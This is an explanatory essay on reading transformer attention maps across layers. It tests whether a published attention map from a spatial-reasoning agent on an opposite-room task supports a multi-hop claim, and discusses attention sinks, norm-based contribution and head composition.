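# Reading attention maps across layers: does a transformer agent use several layers to relate a query to distant context in spatial reasoning?

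## How attention moves information through a transformer agent

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors, called tokens, and moves information between them through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Researchers have since used it to build agents, which are programs that move through an environment, record their observations, and use that record to choose an action or answer a question. Attention assigns a number to each pair of tokens it connects, and researchers often plot these numbers as an image, called an attention map, to show which memories a model used.

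Some researchers compare attention maps across successive layers. If the question attends to one memory in an early layer and another in a later layer, they infer that the model retrieved the first to find the second. Cho, Yoon and Ahn (2024) made this argument in *Spatially-Aware Transformer for Embodied Agents*, using a task about opposite rooms. Whether the inference holds depends partly on what attention computes and partly on how the agent stores its memories.

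### Queries, keys and values

Attention first uses learned matrices to compute shorter vectors from the tokens. The token that collects information supplies a query, and each token it may collect from supplies a key and a value. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers and the value as the information itself. This description is useful, though "seeks" is a metaphor. The query and key serve only to produce a matching score, while the value vector is the content passed to the collecting token.

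The score is the dot product of query and key: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For a query q, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, the formula is

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Each wⱼ is an attention weight. A token "attends to" another token when it gives that token a substantial weight.

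Suppose an agent has seen a red dancer in the north room, a blue one in the east room and a green one in the south room, and now receives a picture of the red dancer as its question. Let the query be (2, 1, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. The keys and values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Memory token | Key | q·k | Divided by √d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red dancer, north room | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (4, 0) |
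| Blue dancer, east room | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 4) |
| Green dancer, south room | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (4, 4) |

The output is 0.844 × (4, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 4) + 0.042 × (4, 4), or about (3.54, 0.62), which is close to the first value vector. Attention blends memories in this way, and it nearly selects a single memory only when that memory's weight is close to 1.

Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, the same three scores would give weights of 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish, which would hamper training.

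An attention map is a picture or table of the attention weights in one head or layer for one input. The weight column above, turned on its side, is an attention map with a single row.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A head is one copy of this operation with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each attention block, so the same token could distribute its weights in eight different ways. A head has no access to what the other heads in its layer retrieve.

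*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to the outputs of attention heads. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's initial encoding. Every head and every later block adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also stress that attention weights determine only which tokens a head draws on, while separate matrices determine what it extracts from them and how it writes the result.

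A feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), follows the attention block. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, sets negative entries to zero (in the original design), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP works on each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens, but it can transform what a token already holds, for instance by turning a code for "north" into a code for "south". An attention block and an MLP together make up a layer, and a transformer stacks several layers.

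The stacking matters for multi-step retrieval because a head in the second layer computes its query from a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. If the first layer added the code for a room, the second layer can match on that room, even though the original question never mentioned it. (Whether a trained model does this is another matter.)

### How an agent's past becomes tokens

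Most of an agent's tokens are memory tokens, each storing one past observation or transition. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a small transformer, with three layers of four attention heads each, to find rewards in mazes it had not encountered before. Each memory token records one step of exploration: the state the agent was in, the action it took, the state it reached and the reward it got. In a five-by-five grid world, each memory token has 26 numbers, ten for each state, five for the action and one for the reward. The query token comes last in the sequence and holds the agent's current state, with zeros in the remaining places. The model computes the next action from the query token's final vector.

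Cho and colleagues also include location in memory. They encode the observation, the time step and the location as three vectors and sum these into one memory token. Their Room Ballet environment builds on a task from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues' *Towards mental time travel* (2021), in which an agent watches dancers perform one after another and must later go to the one who performed a given dance. In Room Ballet, each room holds a dancer whose performance lasts 32 frames, so an agent that makes 40 room visits stores 1,280 observations. The question is a picture of a dancer, and the model predicts a type of dance from the query token. Since each memory token combines appearance, time and location, an attention head could match a memory by any of them, and different layers could use different ones.

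### Memory that changes and memory that stays fixed

In ordinary self-attention, every token computes its own query, attends to other tokens and has its vector updated. The memory tokens, which this section has so far treated as fixed, therefore exchange information with each other at every layer.

Fang and Rajan use this design with a mask that lets each memory token attend to itself and to earlier memories, but never to the query token. Memory tokens can therefore exchange information with one another, but none of it comes from the query. With three layers, only the exchanges in the first two can affect the query token, because information exchanged in the last layer comes too late to reach it.

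The labels on an attention map can become incomplete in later layers. A token that started as a record of the south room may also contain facts about the north room by the second layer, but a figure would normally still label it "south room". The full map is also hard to show because of its size. With 800 stored transitions and one query token, each head produces a square table of 801 rows. A figure that shows only the query token's row omits the other 800, which show how information moves between memories.

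In cross-attention, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. Vaswani and colleagues used it to connect a translation in progress to the source sentence. Cho and colleagues use it to connect a question to a memory "which is the same at every layer". Each of their four layers applies self-attention among the query vectors, then cross-attention to the memory, then an MLP. When the question is a single picture, it is represented by one vector, so the self-attention step has no other token to attend to. Because the memory is fixed, only the query's vector changes from layer to layer.

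Attention maps are much easier to read when the memory is fixed. A token from the south room contains the same observation in the fourth layer as in the first, although each layer may apply different matrices to it. One memory can affect how another is used only through the query's residual stream. The query's row of the attention map, taken for every head and layer, covers all movement of information between tokens.

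Other agents fit neither type. Lampinen and colleagues' agent groups past steps into chunks, scores a summary of each chunk, and applies detailed attention only within the highest-scoring ones. A past step's influence therefore comes from multiplying two weights, one for the chunk and one for the step within it. The agent's memory also keeps the inputs to each layer, whereas Cho and colleagues keep one record for all layers.

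In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020), the agent updates its memories instead of keeping them fixed. It attaches the current goal to every memory, then applies self-attention to the memories several times. The agent's current state enters only after the last round. If the network works through a route step by step, it does so among the memory tokens, and the attention maps from those rounds have no row for a current-state query that could show the steps.

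### Hops

After someone spends an evening walking between the rooms, a friend asks her what happened in the room opposite the red dancer. She first has to recall that the red dancer was in the north room to work out that the question is about the south room. Only then can she recall what she saw there.

A hop is one such retrieval step, in which information found at one token determines or supplies what is retrieved next. Multi-hop retrieval reaches an answer through two or more hops, each dependent on the one before.

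In the example, a transformer with a fixed memory could match the query to the red dancer's appearance in one layer and retrieve "north" from the value vector. An MLP could turn "north" into "south", and a later layer could match the query to "south" and retrieve the dance. Attention in the query's row would shift from the north room to the south room between the two layers.

Self-attention permits another route. In the first layer, if the mask allows it, the south-room memory could collect the appearance of the dancer in the opposite room. In the second layer, the query, a picture of the red dancer, would then match the south-room token directly. This route also combines two memories, but the query's row in the attention map would show only one look-up.

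The word "hop" goes back to Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, a forerunner of the transformer with a fixed memory of stored sentences. The model compares a question vector u with every sentence, takes the weighted sum o of the sentences' output vectors, and adds it to the question, so that the next pass starts from u + o. One of their published examples asks where the milk is, and the correct answer is the hallway. The weights over three passes were:

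| Stored sentence | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John dropped the milk. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| John took the milk there. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sandra went back to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| John moved to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mary went back to the bedroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attention weight moves from the sentence linking the milk with John to the sentence linking John with the hallway. The model learned this from questions and answers alone, without labels marking which sentences mattered.

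Sukhbaatar and colleagues count every pass over the memory as a hop, which is looser than the definition above. Three passes need not mean three dependent steps. The second pass here returns to the sentence the first pass found. In another of their examples, the question "Where is John?" needs only one fact, and all three passes put most of their weight on the same sentence (0.60, 0.98 and 0.96).

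Their error rates suggest that the model made use of the extra passes. On questions that require two facts, with 1,000 training problems per task, the model made 62.0% errors with one pass, 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three. On path finding, the most spatial of their tasks, extra passes hardly helped, and the error stayed near 90%. It fell to 2.3% only in a larger model that had ten times the training data and a nonlinear step after each pass, while every other variant trained on that much data stayed at 66.5% or above. That model differed in several ways at once, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe the nonlinear step as crucial for this task. This fits the rooms example, where the model has to turn "north" into "south" between the two look-ups.

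However, these are averages over separately trained models, and they do not establish that in the milk example the third pass retrieved the hallway because the earlier passes had retrieved John. Multi-hop retrieval in a fixed-memory model would appear as a shift of attention from one memory to another, but the second look-up might have selected the same memory whatever the first one returned. When does an attention map show that a model reached its answer through dependent steps over several layers?

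## The opposite-room experiment and the argument drawn from its map

Cho and colleagues concluded from an attention map that the Spatially-Aware Transformer (SAT), the fixed-memory model that stores a place with every observation, needs several layers for spatial reasoning. The map appears in an appendix to their paper on SAT. They made it to look more closely at how SAT handles a kind of problem on which it had already done well.

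### Accuracy with and without place codes

The first such problem was the Next Ballet task. The agent makes 40 random room visits in a three-by-three grid. It then receives a picture of a dancer and must name the dance in the next room clockwise. (On their project page, Cho and colleagues call this the left room, which is the same room for someone facing the centre of the grid.)

Cho and colleagues compared three models that store different information in memory. T-FIFO stores each observation with its time. T-FIFO+A adds the agent's action, and SAT-FIFO stores each observation with its time and place. FIFO stands for "first in, first out", the rule for discarding old memories, which has no effect here because the memory is large enough to keep everything. SAT-FIFO solved the task, while T-FIFO failed completely. T-FIFO+A did better than T-FIFO but was still far from solving the task. The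 paper plots these results but gives no exact accuracies in the text.

T-FIFO had little chance, since a list of scenes in time order does not determine where any room lies. T-FIFO+A had more useful information, because adding up the moves between two visits shows where the rooms are relative to each other. But its memory tokens never exchange information, so all the adding would have to happen in the query's single vector, in a few look-ups. A transformer that updates its memories might do better. Cho and colleagues say only that inferring space from observations and actions is hard in practice, and perhaps not impossible.

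They got a similar result on what they describe as a harder version of the task. The environment is a photograph of a face cut into a ten-by-ten grid, and the agent takes 256 random steps, seeing one patch at a time. It then receives the patch at a new starting point and a list of 32 moves, and must generate the patches it would see along the way. SAT-FIFO produced good images of faces absent from its training data, and the other two models failed. To succeed, a model has to locate the starting patch, add the moves, and recall what it saw at the resulting position. This resembles the opposite-room problem because the model is shown what something looks like and has to work out where it was to answer.

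### The opposite room

For the attention map, Cho and colleagues changed the question from the next room to the opposite one, in a task they call Opposite Ballet. They also closed the centre room, which has no opposite. The remaining eight rooms form a ring:

| R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | (closed) | R5 |
| R6 | R7 | R8 |

This numbering runs row by row and skips the centre. It makes R2 and R7 opposites, as they are in the published example.

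The agent watches the dance in every room and then receives a picture of one dancer. If the picture shows the dancer from R2, the correct answer is the dance performed in R7. The environment assigns dancers and dances to rooms at random in each episode, and the picture carries no place code, so the model must recall both where the pictured dancer was and which dance was performed in the opposite room. It doesn't need memory to know which rooms are opposites, because the layout never changes and training can build that knowledge into the model's matrices.

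A model needs to find more than one token to name the dance. In the original Ballet task of Lampinen and colleagues, no single step is enough to identify a dance. The clockwise and counterclockwise circles, for instance, take the dancer through nearly the same positions in the opposite order. In Room Ballet, one performance fills 32 memory tokens, so a model that "attends to R7" may be dividing its weight among all of them. If it spread all its weight evenly over one performance, each token would receive only about 0.03.

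### The model

The attention blocks in each of SAT's four layers have two heads, which work with 64 entries each. Token vectors and the MLP's hidden layer both have 128 entries. A place code that the query picked up in layer 1 may still be in its residual stream in layer 4.

The training loss depended only on whether the model predicted the right dance. No label marked R2 or R7 as relevant, so if the model looks up one room and then the other, it learned to do so by itself.

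Between the two look-ups, something has to turn the code for one room into the code for its opposite. In the Room Ballet tasks, Cho and colleagues number the nine cells of the grid row by row, counting the centre, and represent each number by sines and cosines at many frequencies. Under this numbering R2 is cell 2 and R7 is cell 8, and the opposite of cell i is always cell 10 − i. For each frequency ω the code contains sin(ωi) and cos(ωi), and the standard angle formulas give

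sin(ω(10 − i)) = sin(10ω) cos(ωi) − cos(10ω) sin(ωi)

cos(ω(10 − i)) = cos(10ω) cos(ωi) + sin(10ω) sin(ωi)

Since sin(10ω) and cos(10ω) are constants, one fixed matrix converts any room's code into the code of its opposite. An attention head forms its query by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. So if Opposite Ballet uses the same place codes, a head could in principle convert R2's code into R7's while forming the query for its look-up, without an extra layer or an MLP.

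### What the map showed

In the published example, the query attended to R2, the pictured dancer's room, in layer 3 and to R7, the opposite room, in layer 4. Cho and colleagues interpret this as the model first extracting the dancer's location, then using it to find the opposite room. They point out that the query contains no spatial information, and conclude that "to do spatial reasoning, SAT requires several layers". They add that multiple layers allow SAT to solve the problem despite this missing information.

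A correct answer from a model with several layers shows that several layers are enough for the task. Showing that the task requires several layers would also mean ruling out models with fewer, and an attention map from one four-layer model cannot do that by itself.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the route from the map to "requires several layers" has five premises:

1. The query's attention weights in layers 3 and 4 are as the figure shows, and they are typical of how the model handles the task.
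2. When the query gives a room high weight, information from that room moves into the query token.
3. What the query fetched from R2 in layer 3 decided where it looked in layer 4.
4. The model's answer depends on this chain of two look-ups.
5. No shallower computation would give the right answer.

If the first four are true, SAT used two layers in sequence to reach its answer. The word "requires" also needs the fifth.

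The map gives direct evidence for only part of premise 1 and for none of the other premises. It shows the attention weights in one example, for one pair of opposite rooms. Cho and colleagues give no averages over episodes, so a reader cannot tell how often the query attends to the dancer's room in layer 3 and the opposite room in layer 4, or whether it does the same for dancers in the corner rooms. If the query's attention in layer 4 went to one of the other seven rooms at random, it would land on the opposite room one time in seven. That is unlikely in a model that has learned the task, but a single example does little to rule it out. Counting how often the pattern occurs over a few hundred episodes would settle the question and take little compute.

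The appendix also describes one pattern per layer, although each layer has two heads. If that pattern is an average, it could hide a head that attends elsewhere, though the two heads may not differ in where they attend. Cho and colleagues build the plain version of SAT by treating each memory token as its own chunk. In their formula, a single score per chunk sets that chunk's share of attention, and attention within a one-token chunk always gives the token a weight of 1. If the code follows the formula, the two heads draw on the same memories in the same proportions and differ only in what they extract.

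The map provides no evidence for or against premise 2 because it contains attention weights but not value vectors. Even a large weight adds almost nothing to the query if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero.

The case for premise 3 is stronger than the map alone suggests, because the architecture rules out some alternatives. The query starts as a picture of R2's dancer. A token from R7 contains a frame of another dancer, a time and a place, and it never receives information from R2's tokens, so nothing in the original picture could single out R7. If the query reliably attends to the opposite room in layer 4, it must already have obtained information from memory that points there, most plausibly R2's place code.

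But the query could have obtained that code before layer 3. It had already attended to the memory in layers 1 and 2, and the appendix does not show where. Suppose it attended to R2 in layer 1 and kept the place code in its residual stream. In layer 3, it would then have returned to a room whose location it already encoded, much as the second pass in the milk example of Sukhbaatar and colleagues returned to the sentence that the first pass had found. The published map would look the same, and the query would have attended to R7 in layer 4 regardless of what it retrieved in layer 3.

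Maps of every layer make this easier to judge. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) includes them for a small three-layer transformer that has to follow a link from a starting item to a "bridge" item and then to an answer. After 400 training steps, the query in the last layer spread its attention evenly over all the candidates. After 10,000 steps, the query attended to the correct bridge in the second layer and the correct answer in the third, and the model made no errors. Both look-ups became selective while the model was learning the task, which is some evidence that they work together. Cho and colleagues show one model at one moment, so their maps don't allow this comparison.

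Premise 4 concerns the model's output, which an attention map does not show. The task design helps a little, because the environment pairs dancers and dances at random, so a model that is reliably right must somehow combine the place of the pictured dancer with the dance in the opposite room. The good results on Next Ballet suggest that SAT can do this, but the appendix gives no accuracy for Opposite Ballet and does not say whether the model answered correctly in the example shown. Even a correct answer would not show where in the network the model combined the two. It might have had most of what it needed by the end of layer 2. Cho and colleagues report no intervention that would test this, such as blocking the query's access to R2 in layer 3 and checking whether the query still attends to R7 and the model still names the right dance.

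Testing premise 5 would require comparing models of different depth. The Next Ballet experiment varied what the memory contained but used four layers throughout, so it doesn't show how many layers SAT needs. It does show that four layers are not enough when the memory lacks place codes, since T-FIFO also had four layers. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison by training separate models with one, two and three passes over the memory. A two-layer SAT could in principle follow the route that Cho and colleagues describe, fetching the place code in layer 1 and the dance in layer 2. Their conclusion needs a test of whether a one-layer SAT would fail, but they do not report training one.

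## What a single attention weight shows, and what it leaves out

Premises 1 and 2 both concern a single layer. The first is about whether the weights in the published map are typical of the model, and the second is about whether a room with a high weight sends information to the query token.

### Weight, contribution and effect

After a head has added up its weighted value vectors, it passes the sum through an output matrix. Both steps are linear, so the output splits exactly into one piece per memory. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write it as

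output = Σⱼ wⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here xⱼ is the vector of memory token j, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the output matrix. The transformed value f(xⱼ) is what the memory token would add to the query's residual stream if that token received all the attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a memory token's contribution by the length, or norm, of wⱼ f(xⱼ), and call this norm-based analysis.

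Suppose a query divides its attention weight among three memories, and the part of the model that identifies the dance uses only the first of the two numbers in the output.

| Memory | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Length of contribution | Effect on the number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.042, 0.056) | 0.07 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
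| C | 0.2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0 |

An attention map of this head would show A as the main source. B has a seventh of A's weight but contributes about seven times as much to the head's output, because its transformed value is fifty times as long. C makes the largest contribution but has no effect on the answer, because nothing uses the number it changes.

Attention weights are the output of the softmax. Calculating a token's contribution also requires the model's value and output matrices. To measure an effect, a researcher has to change something inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report in *In Transformer We Trust?* that attention maps remain a common debugging tool, despite experiments in which very different weights gave almost the same prediction.

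In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, gives large weights to the separator, a marker at the end of each paragraph. Kobayashi and colleagues later examined BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the separator contributed little despite these weights. The more weight it received, the shorter its transformed value tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

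The lengths of the transformed values were typically within about 22% of their head's average, although in one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Attention weights are therefore a passable guide to how much most tokens contribute in BERT, but a bad one for some of the tokens that stand out most on a map.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the two measures on a problem with known answers. They trained German-to-English translation models, whose cross-attention has a fixed memory like SAT's, and used each measure to guess which German word matched a given English word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they chose the word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the largest contribution. They attribute the improvement mainly to special tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which often received heavy weight but had a short transformed value. Averaged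 over all layers, the error was above 60% with either measure, so many layers are hard to interpret even with a good measure of contribution.

### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention weight but contributes little content. The name comes from Xiao and colleagues, who noticed in 2023 that large language models give heavy weight to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they explained that softmax must put a query's weight somewhere even when nothing matches. Early tokens are well placed to receive it because every later token can attend to them.

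Suppose a head should add something only when the input contains a certain feature. Its weights cannot all be zero, so when the feature is absent, it can avoid adding anything only if the contributions cancel out or nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a task of this kind in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, and the models learned to put the weight on a token with a near-zero value vector.

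They also prove an upper limit on that vector's length. If a token receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then the token's value vector is no longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). With 95% of the weight on one token, V = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.063.

Softmax models need attention sinks to solve some tasks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this for a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens at positions where the output should be zero, their value vectors would have to be near zero, and the model would have nothing to average at the trigger. So as the model's error approaches zero, its weight on the uninformative first token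 must approach 1 at those positions. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also trained models with ReLU attention, which allows all the weights to be zero at once. These models solved the task about as well as the softmax models and had no sinks.

The same constraint applies to SAT. Its query can attend only to memories, and the weights on them must sum to one in each of its four layers. If the model needs two look-ups to name the opposite dance, the other two layers may have none to perform, but their maps will still show weight on some of the rooms.

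#### How sinks form

Sinks develop during training. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in a small language model trained for 20,000 steps. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of the attention weight on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random strings of tokens. The first token's key vector points in a similar direction to most queries, which gives the token a high score, while its value vector is short.

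Gu and colleagues then gave each head an extra learnable key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the new key, and the model performed as well as before. In a one-billion-parameter model, they replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, and performance dropped slightly.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between the first token and later ones to the averaging that attention performs. Averaging many value vectors gives a result with lower variance, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its variance isn't reduced. A few neurons in the MLPs then greatly amplify the difference. Li and colleagues produced sinks at chosen positions by changing the attention mask or by raising a token's variance.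 *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the extremely large values often found in sink tokens appear abruptly in a single layer.

Attention sinks may have no single cause. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) identified several components that produce sinks in GPT-2, and found that other models can lack any one of them and still have sinks.

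#### What sinks do

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much. Over many layers and long texts, repeated averaging would make the tokens' vectors increasingly alike, and weight on a sink slows this down. Larger models should then need stronger sinks, and the researchers found this pattern in the Llama 3.1 family. The share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.8 rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

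One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest.

A token can contribute little and still matter to the output. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on texts that always began with the same marker, then removed the marker at test time. The sink disappeared, and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The marker carried little content, but without it the attention weight it used to absorb had to go to other tokens.

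Among tokens that collect weight from many queries, some send little and others send a lot. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in DINOv2, an image model. Some had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens, and setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations of the image. Others, which they call broadcast sinks, had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every token. Removing that update changed the representations substantially, but replacing it with the update from a different image changed them much less. The broadcast sinks' contributions were therefore large but had little to do with the image. Norm-based analysis alone would not reveal this, because it measures the size of a token's contribution, not whether its content depends on the input.

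Removing one kind of sink can also increase the other. In an image model that Fesser and colleagues trained, gates that let heads switch off their own output reduced near-zero sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. A separate channel for shared information reduced the broadcast sinks to 0.53.

Sinks also occur in models that combine vision and language. According to Ran-Milo, Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that these models give high weight to irrelevant parts of an image. A bright patch on an attention map from an agent with a camera may therefore be a sink with no bearing on the agent's decision. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* reports that in language models that write by repeatedly refining a whole text, sinks can move or vanish from one step to the next, and that masking the strongest ones does little harm.

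#### Could R2 be a sink?

Cho and colleagues describe no special token in SAT's memory, but a model could recognise some tokens in every episode because the first frame always has the same time code and each room always has the same place code. The map would show weight on R2 if layer 3 used the first frame as a sink and the agent started in R2, or if layer 3 sent its spare weight to R2 in every episode.

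One control for both possibilities is to keep the memory from one episode and ask about each of the eight dancers in turn. A sink of this sort would hold its weight whichever dancer is pictured, whereas in a look-up the weight would move to the pictured dancer's room.

### Choices in drawing the map

If Opposite Ballet has 40 room visits, like Next Ballet, each layer of SAT assigns 1,280 weights. Turning these into a picture of eight rooms requires several choices that the appendix text does not describe.

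Averaging over heads can create a pattern that no single head has. If one head gives 0.9 of its weight to R2 and another gives 0.9 to R7, the average makes the query look as if it attends to both rooms about equally. Plotting each head separately avoids this. The problem may not arise in SAT, whose formula gives both heads the same weights.

Summing the weights of all frames from a room gives higher totals to rooms the agent visited more often, even when attention is uniform. If it visited R2 ten times and R7 twice, R2 has 320 memory tokens and R7 has 64. A query that weighted every token equally would give R2 a total of 0.25 and R7 a total of 0.05. These shares are the uniform-attention baseline, and a room's total means little unless it is well above its baseline. Uneven visits are common. On an unconstrained random walk around the ring, a room receives five of the 40 visits on average,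 with a standard deviation of about 2.9.

The number of visits also changes how much total weight a real match receives. Suppose each frame from the pictured dancer's room receives ten times as much weight as any other frame. The room's total would be 0.77 if it had 320 frames and 0.34 if it had 64, although the match is equally strong. A better way to compare episodes is to divide the average weight per frame inside the room by the average outside it, which gives ten in both cases.

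Colours can exaggerate small differences because plotting software often scales each panel from its own smallest value to its largest. Eight rooms with totals between 0.12 and 0.13 would then look as different as rooms with totals of 0 and 0.9. Using one labelled scale for every layer prevents this, and adding a panel of the uniform baseline on the same scale shows readers what no preference looks like.

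An untrained copy of the model controls for patterns that come from the data and the architecture. Frames from the same room share a place code and show the same dancer, so their scores tend to rise and fall together even when the model's matrices are random. An untrained SAT might therefore favour one room by chance, and repeating the test with many random starting points would show how strong such preferences get. This control does not rule out sinks, because sinks are also absent before training.

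The remaining choice is which episode to show. Ran-Milo plots the mean and standard deviation of each weight over 1,000 test examples. Doing the same for Opposite Ballet would require new room labels, such as "pictured dancer's room" and "opposite room", because the dancer's location changes from episode to episode. If the published pattern appeared in all 300 randomly chosen episodes, a reader could be 95% confident that it occurs in at least 99% of episodes.

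Even so, many episodes from one model are weak evidence of what another training run would produce. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their translation model five times and, in each run, matched words using the head with the largest average contribution. The error rate was between 23.6% and 25.7% in four runs and 77.5% in the fifth. A second SAT with a different random start might do its look-ups in other layers or solve the task in another way.

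### What one layer can establish about R2 and R7

The controls would support premise 1 for layer 3 if the weight per frame were much higher in the pictured dancer's room than elsewhere and if, in nearly every episode, it moved when the picture changed.

For premise 2, norm-based analysis can reveal more in SAT than in most models, because each memory token is the sum of an observation, a time code and a place code. The transformation f is linear apart from a constant, so a memory's contribution splits into a part from each. All frames from R2 have the same place code p, and their place parts therefore add up to

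(Σⱼ wⱼ) p W_V W_O, summed over the frames from R2

The room's total weight is thus the right multiplier for the place code, though it can be a misleading measure of how well the room matches the query. If the model rescales each memory token before using it, the sum must include the scaling factors. The size of the place-code term is not enough, because the query also needs something that distinguishes R2 from the other rooms. A researcher should subtract the average of p W_V W_O over all eight rooms from R2's value and measure what remains.

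Cho and colleagues think the query gets the dancer's location in layer 3. If the remaining place part were large, layer 3 would be writing R2's location into the query token, as premise 2 requires. If it were close to zero, the query could not be getting the dancer's location from R2's place code in that layer. The same analysis of layer 4 could show whether observations of the dance in R7 reach the query token.

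Neither measurement would show that the location from R2 caused the query to attend to R7, which is what premise 3 claims.

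## What makes two attention steps a chain

Two attention steps form a chain only if the later one depends on what the earlier one retrieved. In the opposite-room experiment, the query must attend to R7 in layer 4 because of information it retrieved from R2 in layer 3. If the query would have attended to R7 anyway, the map shows two separate look-ups in successive layers, and premise 3 is false.

A head in layer 4 can depend on layer 3 only by using what layer 3 wrote to the residual stream, since heads in different layers have no other connection. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, depending on whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's query, keys or values.

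### Three kinds of composition

In query-composition, an earlier head changes the token that collects information, which changes what that token matches. For example, the query token might pick up the code for R2 in one layer, and a later head might use that code to find R7. Premise 3 is a claim about query-composition.

In key-composition, an earlier head changes the tokens that supply information, and so changes which queries they match. The self-attention route in the rooms example uses key-composition, because the south-room memory takes on the appearance of the dancer opposite before the query attends to it.

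Value-composition changes what a token sends without changing how tokens match. Suppose the south-room memory gives 0.8 of its attention weight to the north room and copies the dance from there. If the query later gives 0.9 of its weight to the south room, it receives the north room's dance with an overall weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but its row in the attention map shows only the south room.

Cho and colleagues keep SAT's memory fixed, which rules out key- and value-composition between look-ups and leaves only query-composition. This makes premise 3 easier to test in SAT than in most transformers.

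### Induction heads

The standard example of composition is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a two-layer language model reads "red north blue east red" and has to predict the next word. The earlier "red" was followed by "north", so "north" is a good guess.

In layer 1, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the token after it, so "north" now also contains the information that "red" came before it. In layer 2, the induction head forms a query from the final "red". The query matches the added information at "north", and the head copies "north" into the prediction. This is key-composition, because the first head changed the key that the second head matched.

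The final token's row of the map is misleading here. In layer 1, the final "red" attends to "east", the word before it, but "east" had no part in the answer. The layer 1 link that mattered is in another row, where "north" attends to the first "red". In layer 2, the final "red" attends to "north". A reader who saw only the final token's row might wrongly conclude that the model went from "east" to "north".

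The pattern is harder to trace in larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that one head in a language model is the clearest previous-token head, but that many other heads also give the previous token substantial weight. Two components of the model's query and key matrices, each spread over several heads, together appear to produce much of this behaviour. A test for composition should therefore add up the contributions of all heads in a layer before concluding that the layer contributed nothing.

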